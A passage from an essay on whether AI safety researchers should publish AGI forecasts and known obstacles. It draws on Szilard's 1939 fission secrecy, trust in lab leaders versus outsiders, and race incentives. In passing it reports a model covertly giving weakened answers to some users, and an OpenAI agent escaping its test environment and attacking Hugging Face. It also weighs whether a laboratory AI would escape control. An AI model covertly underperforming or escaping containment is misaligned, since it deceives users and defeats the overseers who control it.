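Some of the evidence for the forecasts is also public, so an outsider can argue from it without revealing anything confidential. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. It also describes scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably with larger models and more training data. Training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so the company saw plenty of room for growth.

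Other evidence is more sensitive. In an online debate about keeping timelines private, one participant imagined a researcher who expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together neatly. If he publishes that reason, somebody may combine them. As a compromise, another participant suggested that the researcher publish his full probability distribution and state how much of it rests on reasons he is withholding. If he said 70%, colleagues would have to take that share on trust but could examine the other 30% themselves. A third suggested showing the sensitive reasoning to someone both sides trust, who could then report how dangerous it was.

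The participant who proposed the compromise also thought that a forecaster who is probably wrong risks less by giving his reasons. This is true of the idea hazard, since a mistaken theory is a poor guide to building AGI, but the attention hazard is no smaller, because such a theory can still persuade an investor.

### Naming what is missing

The leaders' forecasts don't help a researcher who thinks they are wrong. In another forum discussion, an alignment researcher suspected that AGI was further away than many colleagues believed, but hesitated to explain why, because any list of missing capabilities clear enough to convince them would also serve as a research plan. But silence left colleagues distressed, and some might stop saving money while others might neglect research that would be useful only in the long term. The field could also lose credibility if AGI failed to arrive when expected.

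This researcher wanted to say that AGI was far off, which would tend to calm a race. The only danger was in sharing the reasons for that view, so a chief executive's announcement that AGI was near did not reduce it.

One reply was that bottlenecks often persist because nobody knows how to remove them, not because nobody has noticed them. The same person thought researchers are so attached to their own approaches that they are hard to redirect even on purpose. A second reply was that many people's stated reasons for expecting AGI soon contain mistakes, which a critic can correct without listing what AI lacks.

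The safety company employees who had asked readers in February 2023 not to name obstacles could not think of any that would survive six months of serious effort. But nobody could test that estimate properly without discussing particular obstacles. One commenter bet that ten authors from the main machine learning conferences could together name more than ten well-defined obstacles. Others recalled a published survey of experts on the limits of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. If obstacles were that easy to find, leaving them out of one forum thread did little to keep them from spreading.

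A commenter who had worked on AI on and off since 1979 saw an obstacle but kept it to himself. He had mixed feelings about staying silent because he suspected that people were already working on it. Another forum post later described the obstacle at length, calling it "agency overhang", a gap between how intelligent language models were and how well they could act on their own. He then saw no point in further secrecy and named it.

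His version of the already-public argument is sound because the other post contained the same information in more detail and had reached the same readers. A lab leader's forecast would not have justified ending his silence, because it would not have described the obstacle.

Anthropic had also named obstacles. In 2023 it listed five abilities that had seemed in 2019 like possible "walls" for AI: handling images and sound as well as text, logical reasoning, learning quickly, transferring what it learns between tasks, and long-term memory. It said that several walls had fallen, including the first two, so readers could guess that some of the others remained. A researcher therefore adds almost nothing by saying that AI needs better long-term memory, but may add a great deal by explaining exactly why existing methods fail to provide it.

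### What Anthropic publishes and what it withholds

In the same text, Anthropic defined capabilities research as work that makes AI better at any sort of task, and said it generally did not publish such work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was also cautious about demonstrating capabilities. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research at first and began deploying it only when publicly available systems had nearly caught up.

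The policy left many cases unclear. Anthropic did publish methods for making AI more helpful, honest and harmless, and acknowledged that these were often economically valuable. A rival could use them to make a better product.

Hassabis was moving in the same direction. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that he suggested the industry's culture of open publication might need to end. It also argues that particular papers matter, and that DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper on scaling laws, for instance, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. So in 2023 two of the three companies were giving timeframes for powerful AI while becoming more guarded about methods. They evidently regarded these as separate disclosures, though a company also has commercial reasons to hide its methods. By December 2025, Stanford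 HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

Anthropic now publishes a great deal about what its models can do. Its February 2026 risk report describes system cards, which assess each new model for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic promises further risk reports every three to six months. In *Voluntary commitments*, the company says it also shares some of its research on emerging risks, such as AI that does AI research by itself. These publications provide evidence about how close powerful AI is, but such evidence need not reveal how the company trained the models.

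Anthropic has also released stronger models. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's claim that the company's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and that it then did so with Claude 3 Opus and later models. A powerful model can help other developers even if its maker never publishes a paper. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed new limits on help with frontier AI development in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card, as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, explained the limits by a concern about "accelerating other AI developers" who might lack comparable safeguards.

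At first, Fable 5 gave such users deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers began protesting within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them. It had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everybody else. He said frontier research would continue to advance and power would become more unequal. His objection also applies to unpublished papers, since a company that keeps a technique secret slows its rivals but can still use the technique.

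### Szilard's attempt at silence in 1939

Physicists had a similar argument about nuclear fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each fission releases ν neutrons and a fraction *f* of them split another nucleus, a chain reaction sustains itself when ν*f* is at least 1. With two neutrons per fission, half of them must split another nucleus. With three, a third is enough, and with four, a quarter. The number of neutrons therefore mattered a great deal in judging whether a reactor or bomb was feasible.

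In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed the dispute from letters, telegrams and interviews. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought the idea was "Nuts!" but agreed to abide by a majority decision. In March he had the journal hold back papers the Columbia group had already submitted.

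By then Joliot's team had published its finding that fission releases neutrons. When the news reached New York, Fermi concluded that there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number was still unpublished, so only part of the information was public.

Szilard and his friends came close to an agreement. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the main American physics journal supported them. But Joliot's team cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work in February. This was a misunderstanding, because the Washington group had detected a trickle of neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. A later press release had wrongly described the French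 discovery as a confirmation of that result.

Szilard explained the difference, but Joliot replied that he would publish anyway. His team believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to rivals, and doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. The mistake was therefore only one of the reasons the plan failed, but it shows how easily someone who wants to publish can believe that the important part is already public.

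On April 22 the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

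By then newspapers had begun to discuss atomic weapons. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery in 1939, calls it "common knowledge" that a bomb was closer to reality. A specific piece of evidence could still prompt governments to act after the general idea was public. Some of these scientists might have approached their governments within months anyway, since other laboratories could have measured the same number.

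### What later restraint protected

After war broke out, physicists withheld more, and the effect depended on what they withheld. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor would run if someone could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. None of them published this, but their silence hid little from the other experts, who had already reached the same conclusion.

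The solution was much harder to find. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart writes that publishing the American value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

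His caution is justified. American secrecy did not cause the German error, but it left the Germans without a published result that might have made them check their work. A correct value would not by itself have given Germany a bomb, and Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes the Nazis as in no rush to use fission research. The case of graphite, the form of carbon used in reactors, is therefore good evidence that a specific result can stay valuable to a rival long after the general idea is public, but weak evidence that withholding one decided the outcome. The secrecy also harmed allies, because the French physicists who escaped to England favoured deuterium and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice.

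In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. Weeks later two physicists at Berkeley reported the first step in producing it without noticing the connection with fission. Their article caused an outcry, which helped Gregory Breit persuade journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that the physicists who wrote them would not lose credit. Wasil and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI labs, which would store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

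### Flerov and the missing papers

Silence can be informative. In the popular story, retold in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

The inference is believable, since Breit's committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research two years earlier. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, also quotes a later recollection by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the project's leader, Igor Kurchatov. Golovin said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

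But Moscow knew of the British and American efforts before Flerov wrote his letter. According to *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, Soviet intelligence uncovered them shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and the reports made the Kremlin take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already proposed military use of atomic energy, prompted by research papers mostly published abroad. Flerov's proposal, prompted by the missing papers, came later. The silence gave him a real clue, but spies probably did more to start the programme.

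Researchers who keep quiet about AGI dates leave no such gap in the journals, but their actions can still reveal when they expect AGI, for example if they abandon a ten-year project for one they can finish in two years.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Szilard knew which number to keep secret because whether carbon would work depended on something a laboratory could measure. No known measurement settles whether an AI method will lead to AGI, and people don't agree on what AGI is. A researcher may therefore withhold a harmless idea, or publish a dangerous one as the Berkeley physicists did, and no colleague can tell which ideas are dangerous.

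Physicists also had fewer channels to close. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers often post papers and code online themselves. Unlike Fermi's reactor, AI companies' systems are open to paying customers, so a competitor can learn from a model's answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American companies have begun sharing information to detect Chinese rivals who do this.

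The war also made restraint possible. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier. AI researchers do not agree that they face a comparable emergency, and their employers compete for customers.

The greatest difference is the purpose of the silence. Szilard feared a German bomb, and while he was urging secrecy, he and Einstein also helped bring about an American government committee on uranium. He wanted one side to go faster than the other. The AI researchers who kept quiet wanted everyone to be more careful, including their own country and the labs they liked best. A company that keeps its techniques from rivals but uses them to race ahead is doing what Szilard wanted, not what those researchers wanted.

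## Whether outside voices add independent credibility

A researcher with no secrets to reveal may still give listeners new evidence, because they have less reason to doubt the researcher than to doubt a chief executive. AI companies raise money more easily when investors believe that AGI is near. An outside voice, meaning a speaker with no job, equity or commercial stake in a frontier AI company, does not share in that benefit. If listeners take this into account, the same forecast is stronger evidence coming from an outsider.

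### Why listeners discount what leaders say

Some critics think lab leaders' warnings are as self-serving as their promises. In the last century, cigarette companies responded to evidence against their products by calling for more research. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with talk of possible future dangers. On this view, a chief executive who says AI could end the world is also telling investors how powerful his product is.

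Most Americans do not seem to dismiss AI executives' warnings as marketing. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, about half said the executives sincerely believe their warnings that AI could destroy humanity, while 26% called such warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

But listeners also have reason to discount a sincere leader's claim that AGI is near, because he may be mistaken. People who already thought AGI was near were more likely to start companies to build it, and a founder who has raised billions of dollars on that belief will find it hard to give up.

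### How much an outsider can add

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. A lab leader would say AGI is near with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, or 1.5. An outsider would say AGI is near with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.15 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 4. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

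The listener updates by multiplying his odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The leader's statement raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. If the outsider then agrees, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%.

Even when AGI is near, the outsider is less likely than the leader to say so, but his statement is stronger evidence because he would so rarely make it if it were false. The order of the statements doesn't matter. If the listener hears the outsider first, his confidence that AGI is near rises from 10% to about 31%, then to 40% after he hears the leader. The outsider's statement is therefore no weaker as evidence when the leader speaks first, and a bare forecast can still change what people believe after every chief executive has made one.

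| What the listener hears after the leader | Likelihood ratio | Chance he gives to AGI being near |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | None | 14% |
| An independent outsider agrees | 4 | 40% |
| An outsider agrees, but may only be repeating the leader (even chance) | 1.4 | 19% |
| An outsider agrees, but is certainly repeating the leader | 1 | 14% |
| An outsider who would have spoken up stays silent | 0.47 | 7% |

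An outsider's silence can lower the listener's estimate that AGI is near, because the outsider would stay silent with probability 0.4 if AGI were near and 0.85 if it were not. The listener ends up at 7%, lower than before the leader spoke. This happens only if the listener expects outsiders to say what they think. If he knows that some safety researchers keep quiet because they fear a race, he learns nothing from their silence. An official who has never heard of attention hazards may not know this, and may conclude that the experts disagree with the chief executives.

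### Independent motives and independent evidence

The 40% figure depends on the outsider having formed his own view. Suppose he is equally likely to have done that or to be repeating the leader. The probability that he says AGI is near is then 0.8 if it is near (half of 0.6 plus half of 1) and 0.575 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of his statement drops from 4 to 1.4. Even a one-in-ten chance that he is repeating the leader leaves the listener at 31% instead of 40%.

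A speaker can have independent motives without having independent evidence. A university scientist with no shares in an AI company may still base his forecast on test results that the companies chose to publish. A former employee has seen unpublished results, but they may be the same ones that convinced his chief executive, and he discussed them with the same colleagues. The scientist can still check the companies' reasoning, and the former employee can say whether the companies' public statements match what they know. But neither is as informative as someone who studied the question separately.

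Researchers who share a funder are only partly independent. A donor who thinks AGI is near will tend to support people who agree, so ten grantees may give the same forecast without any pressure from the donor. Safety organisations have no stake in a lab, but they can raise more money when the public believes their warnings.

Organised campaigns make it harder to tell how many voices are independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology got advice on warning the public about rogue AI. Groups worried about AI were recruiting such creators. If five of them give the same warning, they may all be repeating one argument.

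In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined lab scientists in signing a paper on an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI can improve AI. Hinton and Bengio are two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, and neither works for a frontier AI company. If three independent outsiders each had a likelihood ratio of 4, they would raise the listener's confidence from 14% to 91%. If all three relied on the same evidence and reasoning, they might raise it only to 40%. Co-authors have usually read the same drafts and persuaded each other, so their signatures are closer to the second case.

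Hinton's and Bengio's signatures still show that two people who aren't paid by a lab found the argument convincing. But outsiders can judge the argument more easily than how much research AI already does inside a company. OpenAI, for example, used its own measurements to decide that it had built an AI "research intern". The two men's support therefore adds more credibility to the paper's logic than to any figures that only the labs can check.

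### Speakers who gave something up

Some speakers have given up a financial interest to try to show that they are not protecting one. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He was 75 and had been at Google for about a decade, so he probably gave up less than a younger employee would have. His expertise and change of mind did more to make his warning informative than any financial loss did.

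Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more money when he left OpenAI in 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned. But Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused, so his choice is still good evidence that he meant what he said.

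The most widely read resignation came on September 8, 2026. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views two days later.

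Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees' shares there vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he is not strictly an outside voice. He could gain if his warning convinces investors that OpenAI is close to superintelligence, or lose if it leads to tight regulation. But he accused OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote OpenAI.

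Giving up money can show that someone sincerely expects a catastrophe, because it costs a believer less than it costs a pretender. Someone who expects one by 2030 has little use for shares he would sell in 2035, whereas someone who is pretending gives up the shares' full value. The signal is imperfect because resigning can bring fame, a book contract or a job at an organisation that admires the decision.

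Coxon may have added most by describing what other people believe. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who try to sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". Unlike outsiders, he was in a position to hear such conversations. A listener who trusts him on this should be less skeptical of the leaders' own warnings.

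Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's work on alignment science. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger still has his job, so he has not made a comparable sacrifice. But he admitted that his own company lacks a plan for its central problem, which its investors and customers might not welcome.

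### Why sincerity is not accuracy

A person who gives up a fortune proves at most that he believes what he says. Suppose a listener is certain that a former employee is sincere, and that employees like him conclude that AGI is near 60% of the time when it is and 40% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, the same as for the leader in the earlier example. Giving up more money wouldn't raise the ratio, because the listener is already certain that he is sincere.

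In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. It did not happen in that time. The story is second-hand and the engineer is unnamed, but it shows how someone with inside knowledge can be completely certain and still be wrong.

Listeners also hear far more from employees who resign in alarm than from those who see the same results and keep working. If 1,000 employees each have a 0.2% chance of becoming mistakenly convinced of disaster and resigning over it, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. One resignation from a large company is therefore weak evidence about AI, even if the person resigning is honest and well informed. The number of people who agree with that person is more informative, provided they did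 not simply persuade each other.

### Whom people say they trust

Polling suggests that many Americans trust scientists more than executives on AI. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults in May 2026 for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). In that survey, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than any other group in the question. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all". The 54% combines two answers and the 13% covers only one, so comparing them exaggerates the gap.

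Daily AI users trusted an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress to judge AI regulation, by 44% to 34%, while adults as a whole preferred their member of Congress, by 34% to 26%. Outsiders may therefore have less of an advantage with enthusiastic AI users than with the general public. The same would be true of investors, one of the audiences that matter most to the race, if they resemble those users.

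Young adults are particularly suspicious of executives. CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that most distrusted all nine executives on the list. Of those surveyed, 69% did not trust Altman and 70% did not trust Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. That month Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). Distrust was already high in August 2023, when 82% of voters in a poll cited by Public Citizen did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

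None of these questions measured whether people believe what executives say about AGI. Someone can think Altman would act irresponsibly and still believe his forecast, and perhaps find it more alarming. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought executives were sincere about extinction, a month after the young adults had judged them so harshly on responsibility. The polls therefore show that people distrust executives' conduct, but not how much people discount their forecasts.

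Trust in "independent scientists" may not extend to AI researchers. A 2025 study described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the public views AI science and AI scientists more negatively than science in general. It also found these views less politicised than views of climate science, which would help a researcher who wants both parties to listen.

A message from an untrustworthy source can also become more convincing over time, as people remember the message but forget who said it. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) traces this "sleeper effect" to research by Hovland and Weiss in 1951. Listeners who dismissed Altman's forecast in 2025 may therefore give it more weight in 2027.

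### Experiments with AI warnings

Experiments, unlike polls, can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message, but only if every group gets the same message. The closest test of lab leaders as messengers did not meet this condition. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions while listening to scripts about AI risk. The July script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

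In August Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious says the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that listeners stopped treating catastrophe as far-fetched. But the script removed the executives and added a real incident at the same time. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The result supports the view that events persuade better than executives' opinions, but leaves open whether an independent scientist would have persuaded conservatives in July. Engagious gives no sample size or numerical effect.

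A much larger experiment did vary the messenger. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Positive messages raised the average by about 20 points on a belief scale from −100 to 100, whoever delivered them. Negative messages lowered it by 28 points when they came from a scientist and 30 when they came from a journalist.

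Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger made a clear difference to only one of the outcomes they measured, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. They also cite an earlier experiment on household heating choices, in which the content made a difference but the speaker's knowledge and trustworthiness did not. These results are some evidence against outsiders having a large advantage. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups heard scientific evidence. Neither speaker had an obvious financial stake in the claim, whereas the relevant comparison here is between someone who profits from belief in AGI and someone who does not.

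Other experiments also varied the message. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, but their arguments and styles differed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, in which headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested themes on 1,063 people, existential risk mobilised them least, while jobs and children mobilised them most. These last two studies can help a speaker choose a topic, but they don't show who should speak.

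Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a public discussion of Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience chose to attend and heard one set of speakers, so the survey doesn't show how a lab leader would have done. It does suggest that an outsider persuades mainly people who haven't yet heard much about the subject.

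Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's post spread enormously even though others had already said much of the same. Coxon's sacrifice may explain this, but so may Hubinger's public agreement or the hacking incident that summer, so the post is not a clean natural experiment. None of these studies tests the same AGI forecast while varying only whether it comes from a chief executive, a former employee or an independent scientist. The likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 4 are therefore still only illustrations, and the real difference could be much smaller.

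### Outsiders who expect AGI later

Many outsiders would not confirm what the lab leaders say, though people who want them to speak sometimes assume they would. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts in the panel's first surveys fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

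In the spring of 2026, there was still a gap between forecasters and Anthropic, which had expected powerful AI by early 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

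The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts may also take years to agree that a system qualifies. Part of the gap therefore comes from the question's requirements, and some panellists may expect systems like Amodei's "powerful AI" well before 2050.

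The panel may also be too slow to change its mind, and neither independence from the labs nor sincerity guarantees accuracy. Its members forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and all three groups' medians were between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model to its chart that could already complete tasks of three hours and six minutes. Experts had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact since the previous summer.

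But a panel has one clear advantage over public debate because everyone on it is asked the same question. Researchers who think AGI is near have much more reason to speak publicly than those who expect it in 2050. If only the first group speaks, listeners will overestimate how much outsiders agree with the leaders. In the worked example, an outsider who says that AGI is not near lowers the listener's estimate from 14% to 7%, just as unexpected silence did. More independent voices could therefore weaken the public's belief in short timelines, provided the doubters speak too.

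### Forecasts with secret reasons

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, raised a different problem in her 2019 post "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people should be suspicious of short timelines when forecasters keep their reasons secret. If a researcher says that AGI is near but that explaining why would be dangerous, listeners can't check his reasons and have to take his word for it.

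Secrecy weakens even an honest researcher's testimony, because someone with excellent secret reasons will say he can't share them, but so will someone whose reasons are poor or who has only heard from colleagues that good reasons exist. If people make such statements with probability 0.5 when AGI is near and 0.4 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. A listener who starts at 10% then moves only to about 12%, compared with 31% for the independent outsider in the example, so secrecy removes most of the advantage of the outsider's independence.

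A speaker can have good reasons for a claim and keep them secret. In the summer of 1940, Fermi could have said that a reactor was feasible and declined to explain why, and he would have been right. Listeners who cannot check a claim are sensible to be suspicious, but they will sometimes ignore someone who knows something important. If a researcher argues from public evidence and withholds only techniques, listeners can check at least part of his case.

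If a researcher has kept quiet for years and gives his forecast only after the heads of three companies have given theirs, listeners cannot easily tell whether he reached it independently or followed them. He could show that he already held the view if he had left a dated forecast with someone trustworthy before they spoke, much as Breit planned to preserve the original dates of physicists' withheld papers.

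## Whether credible warnings also speed up the race

People who want safety researchers to speak out often argue that a warning does no harm, because everyone who matters already knows that AGI may be near, and that it does good, because listeners trust an outsider more than a chief executive. These claims contradict each other if they concern the same listener and the same message. In the earlier worked example, an independent outsider raised a listener's confidence that AGI was near from 14% to 40%. Suppose the listener is a minister who will act once he thinks the chance is above a third, either by proposing a safety law or by funding a national AGI project. The outsider's warning can lead to the law only if it changes the minister's mind, and in that case it can also lead to the project.

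The weak version of the already-public argument still holds, because it accepts some harm for a larger benefit. The strong version requires a reason why outsiders would persuade people to be careful without persuading anyone to race, and there are at least three possible reasons.

### Builders who know and regulators who do not

The warning might reach both the people who build AI and legislators. The builders have believed in AGI for years, so an outsider barely affects them, but many legislators have never thought about it and could still learn something. On this view, nearly all the risk of speeding up the race comes from how builders would react to the warning, while nearly all the benefit comes from informing regulators.

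This requires regulators who can restrain a race but not join one. State legislators in Massachusetts, for example, have considered mandatory outside audits of AI companies and are very unlikely to launch an AGI project themselves. But national governments both regulate and compete. On September 8, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters", as Axios reported. Two months later he was promoting talks with China on the risks of the same technology. A speaker who warns Bessent as a regulator therefore also reaches him as a competitor.

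A speaker also cannot easily choose who hears a warning. A private briefing to a state legislator stays fairly contained, but any defence ministry can read an open letter, including those of countries that have not yet decided whether AGI is worth spending $50 billion on.

### Danger to whoever builds it

If chief executives have already told the world that AGI is powerful and near, outsiders might instead warn that it is dangerous to the country that builds it. Karnofsky feared that listeners would miss this half of the message, and somebody who takes it in has less reason to hurry.

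One participant in a forum discussion doubted that convincing officials of the danger would be enough to stop them from building a powerful AI. Officials may believe that they can build one in a sealed laboratory, study it there, and decide later whether to use it. They would want their own system to study before negotiating treaties or setting red lines for rivals. Even if a speaker convinced them that they could never safely deploy the system, they might still build it. The more dangerous they thought it was, the more they would spend on building it, unless they also believed that it would escape their control inside the laboratory. Another participant replied that nobody yet had really strong arguments that it would escape.

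A small calculation shows why the laboratory matters so much. Suppose an official values winning the race at 1, values not winning it at 0, and values a catastrophe at −10. He assumes that China will race whatever he does. If he holds back, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe caused by China's AI. If he races, his haste adds *e* to that probability, and he has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Racing looks better to him when

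(1 − d − e)/2 > 10e.

| Danger if he holds back (*d*) | Danger added by his own haste (*e*) | Value of racing minus value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.60 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An official who believes his laboratory is secure sets *e* at zero, so he races even if he thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, because he would face that danger anyway. He holds back only if he thinks his own haste adds to it. When *d* is 10%, an extra 4.3 percentage points are enough to change his mind. Making AI sound more frightening raises only *d*, which helps a little, but a speaker who wants restraint mostly needs to raise *e*.

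He can also challenge the assumption about China. If both countries would hold back together and that would remove the danger, holding back is worth 0 to the official. Racing at a 10% danger is worth −0.55, so the official would prefer a deal, but he needs some way to know that China is keeping it.

OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave outsiders better evidence about laboratories than they had during the forum discussion. After the attack, an official who had believed that laboratories were sealed had reason to raise *e*. But Bessent made his remark about China several weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

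### Few can race, but many must agree to slow down

Racing might also take fewer people than slowing down. A few believers with money can start a race, and they already have. Slowing down takes agreement among companies, legislators and governments, and most of those people have not made up their minds. If so, convincing one more person would add little to the race and might bring agreement closer, even if that person hears exactly what the racers heard.

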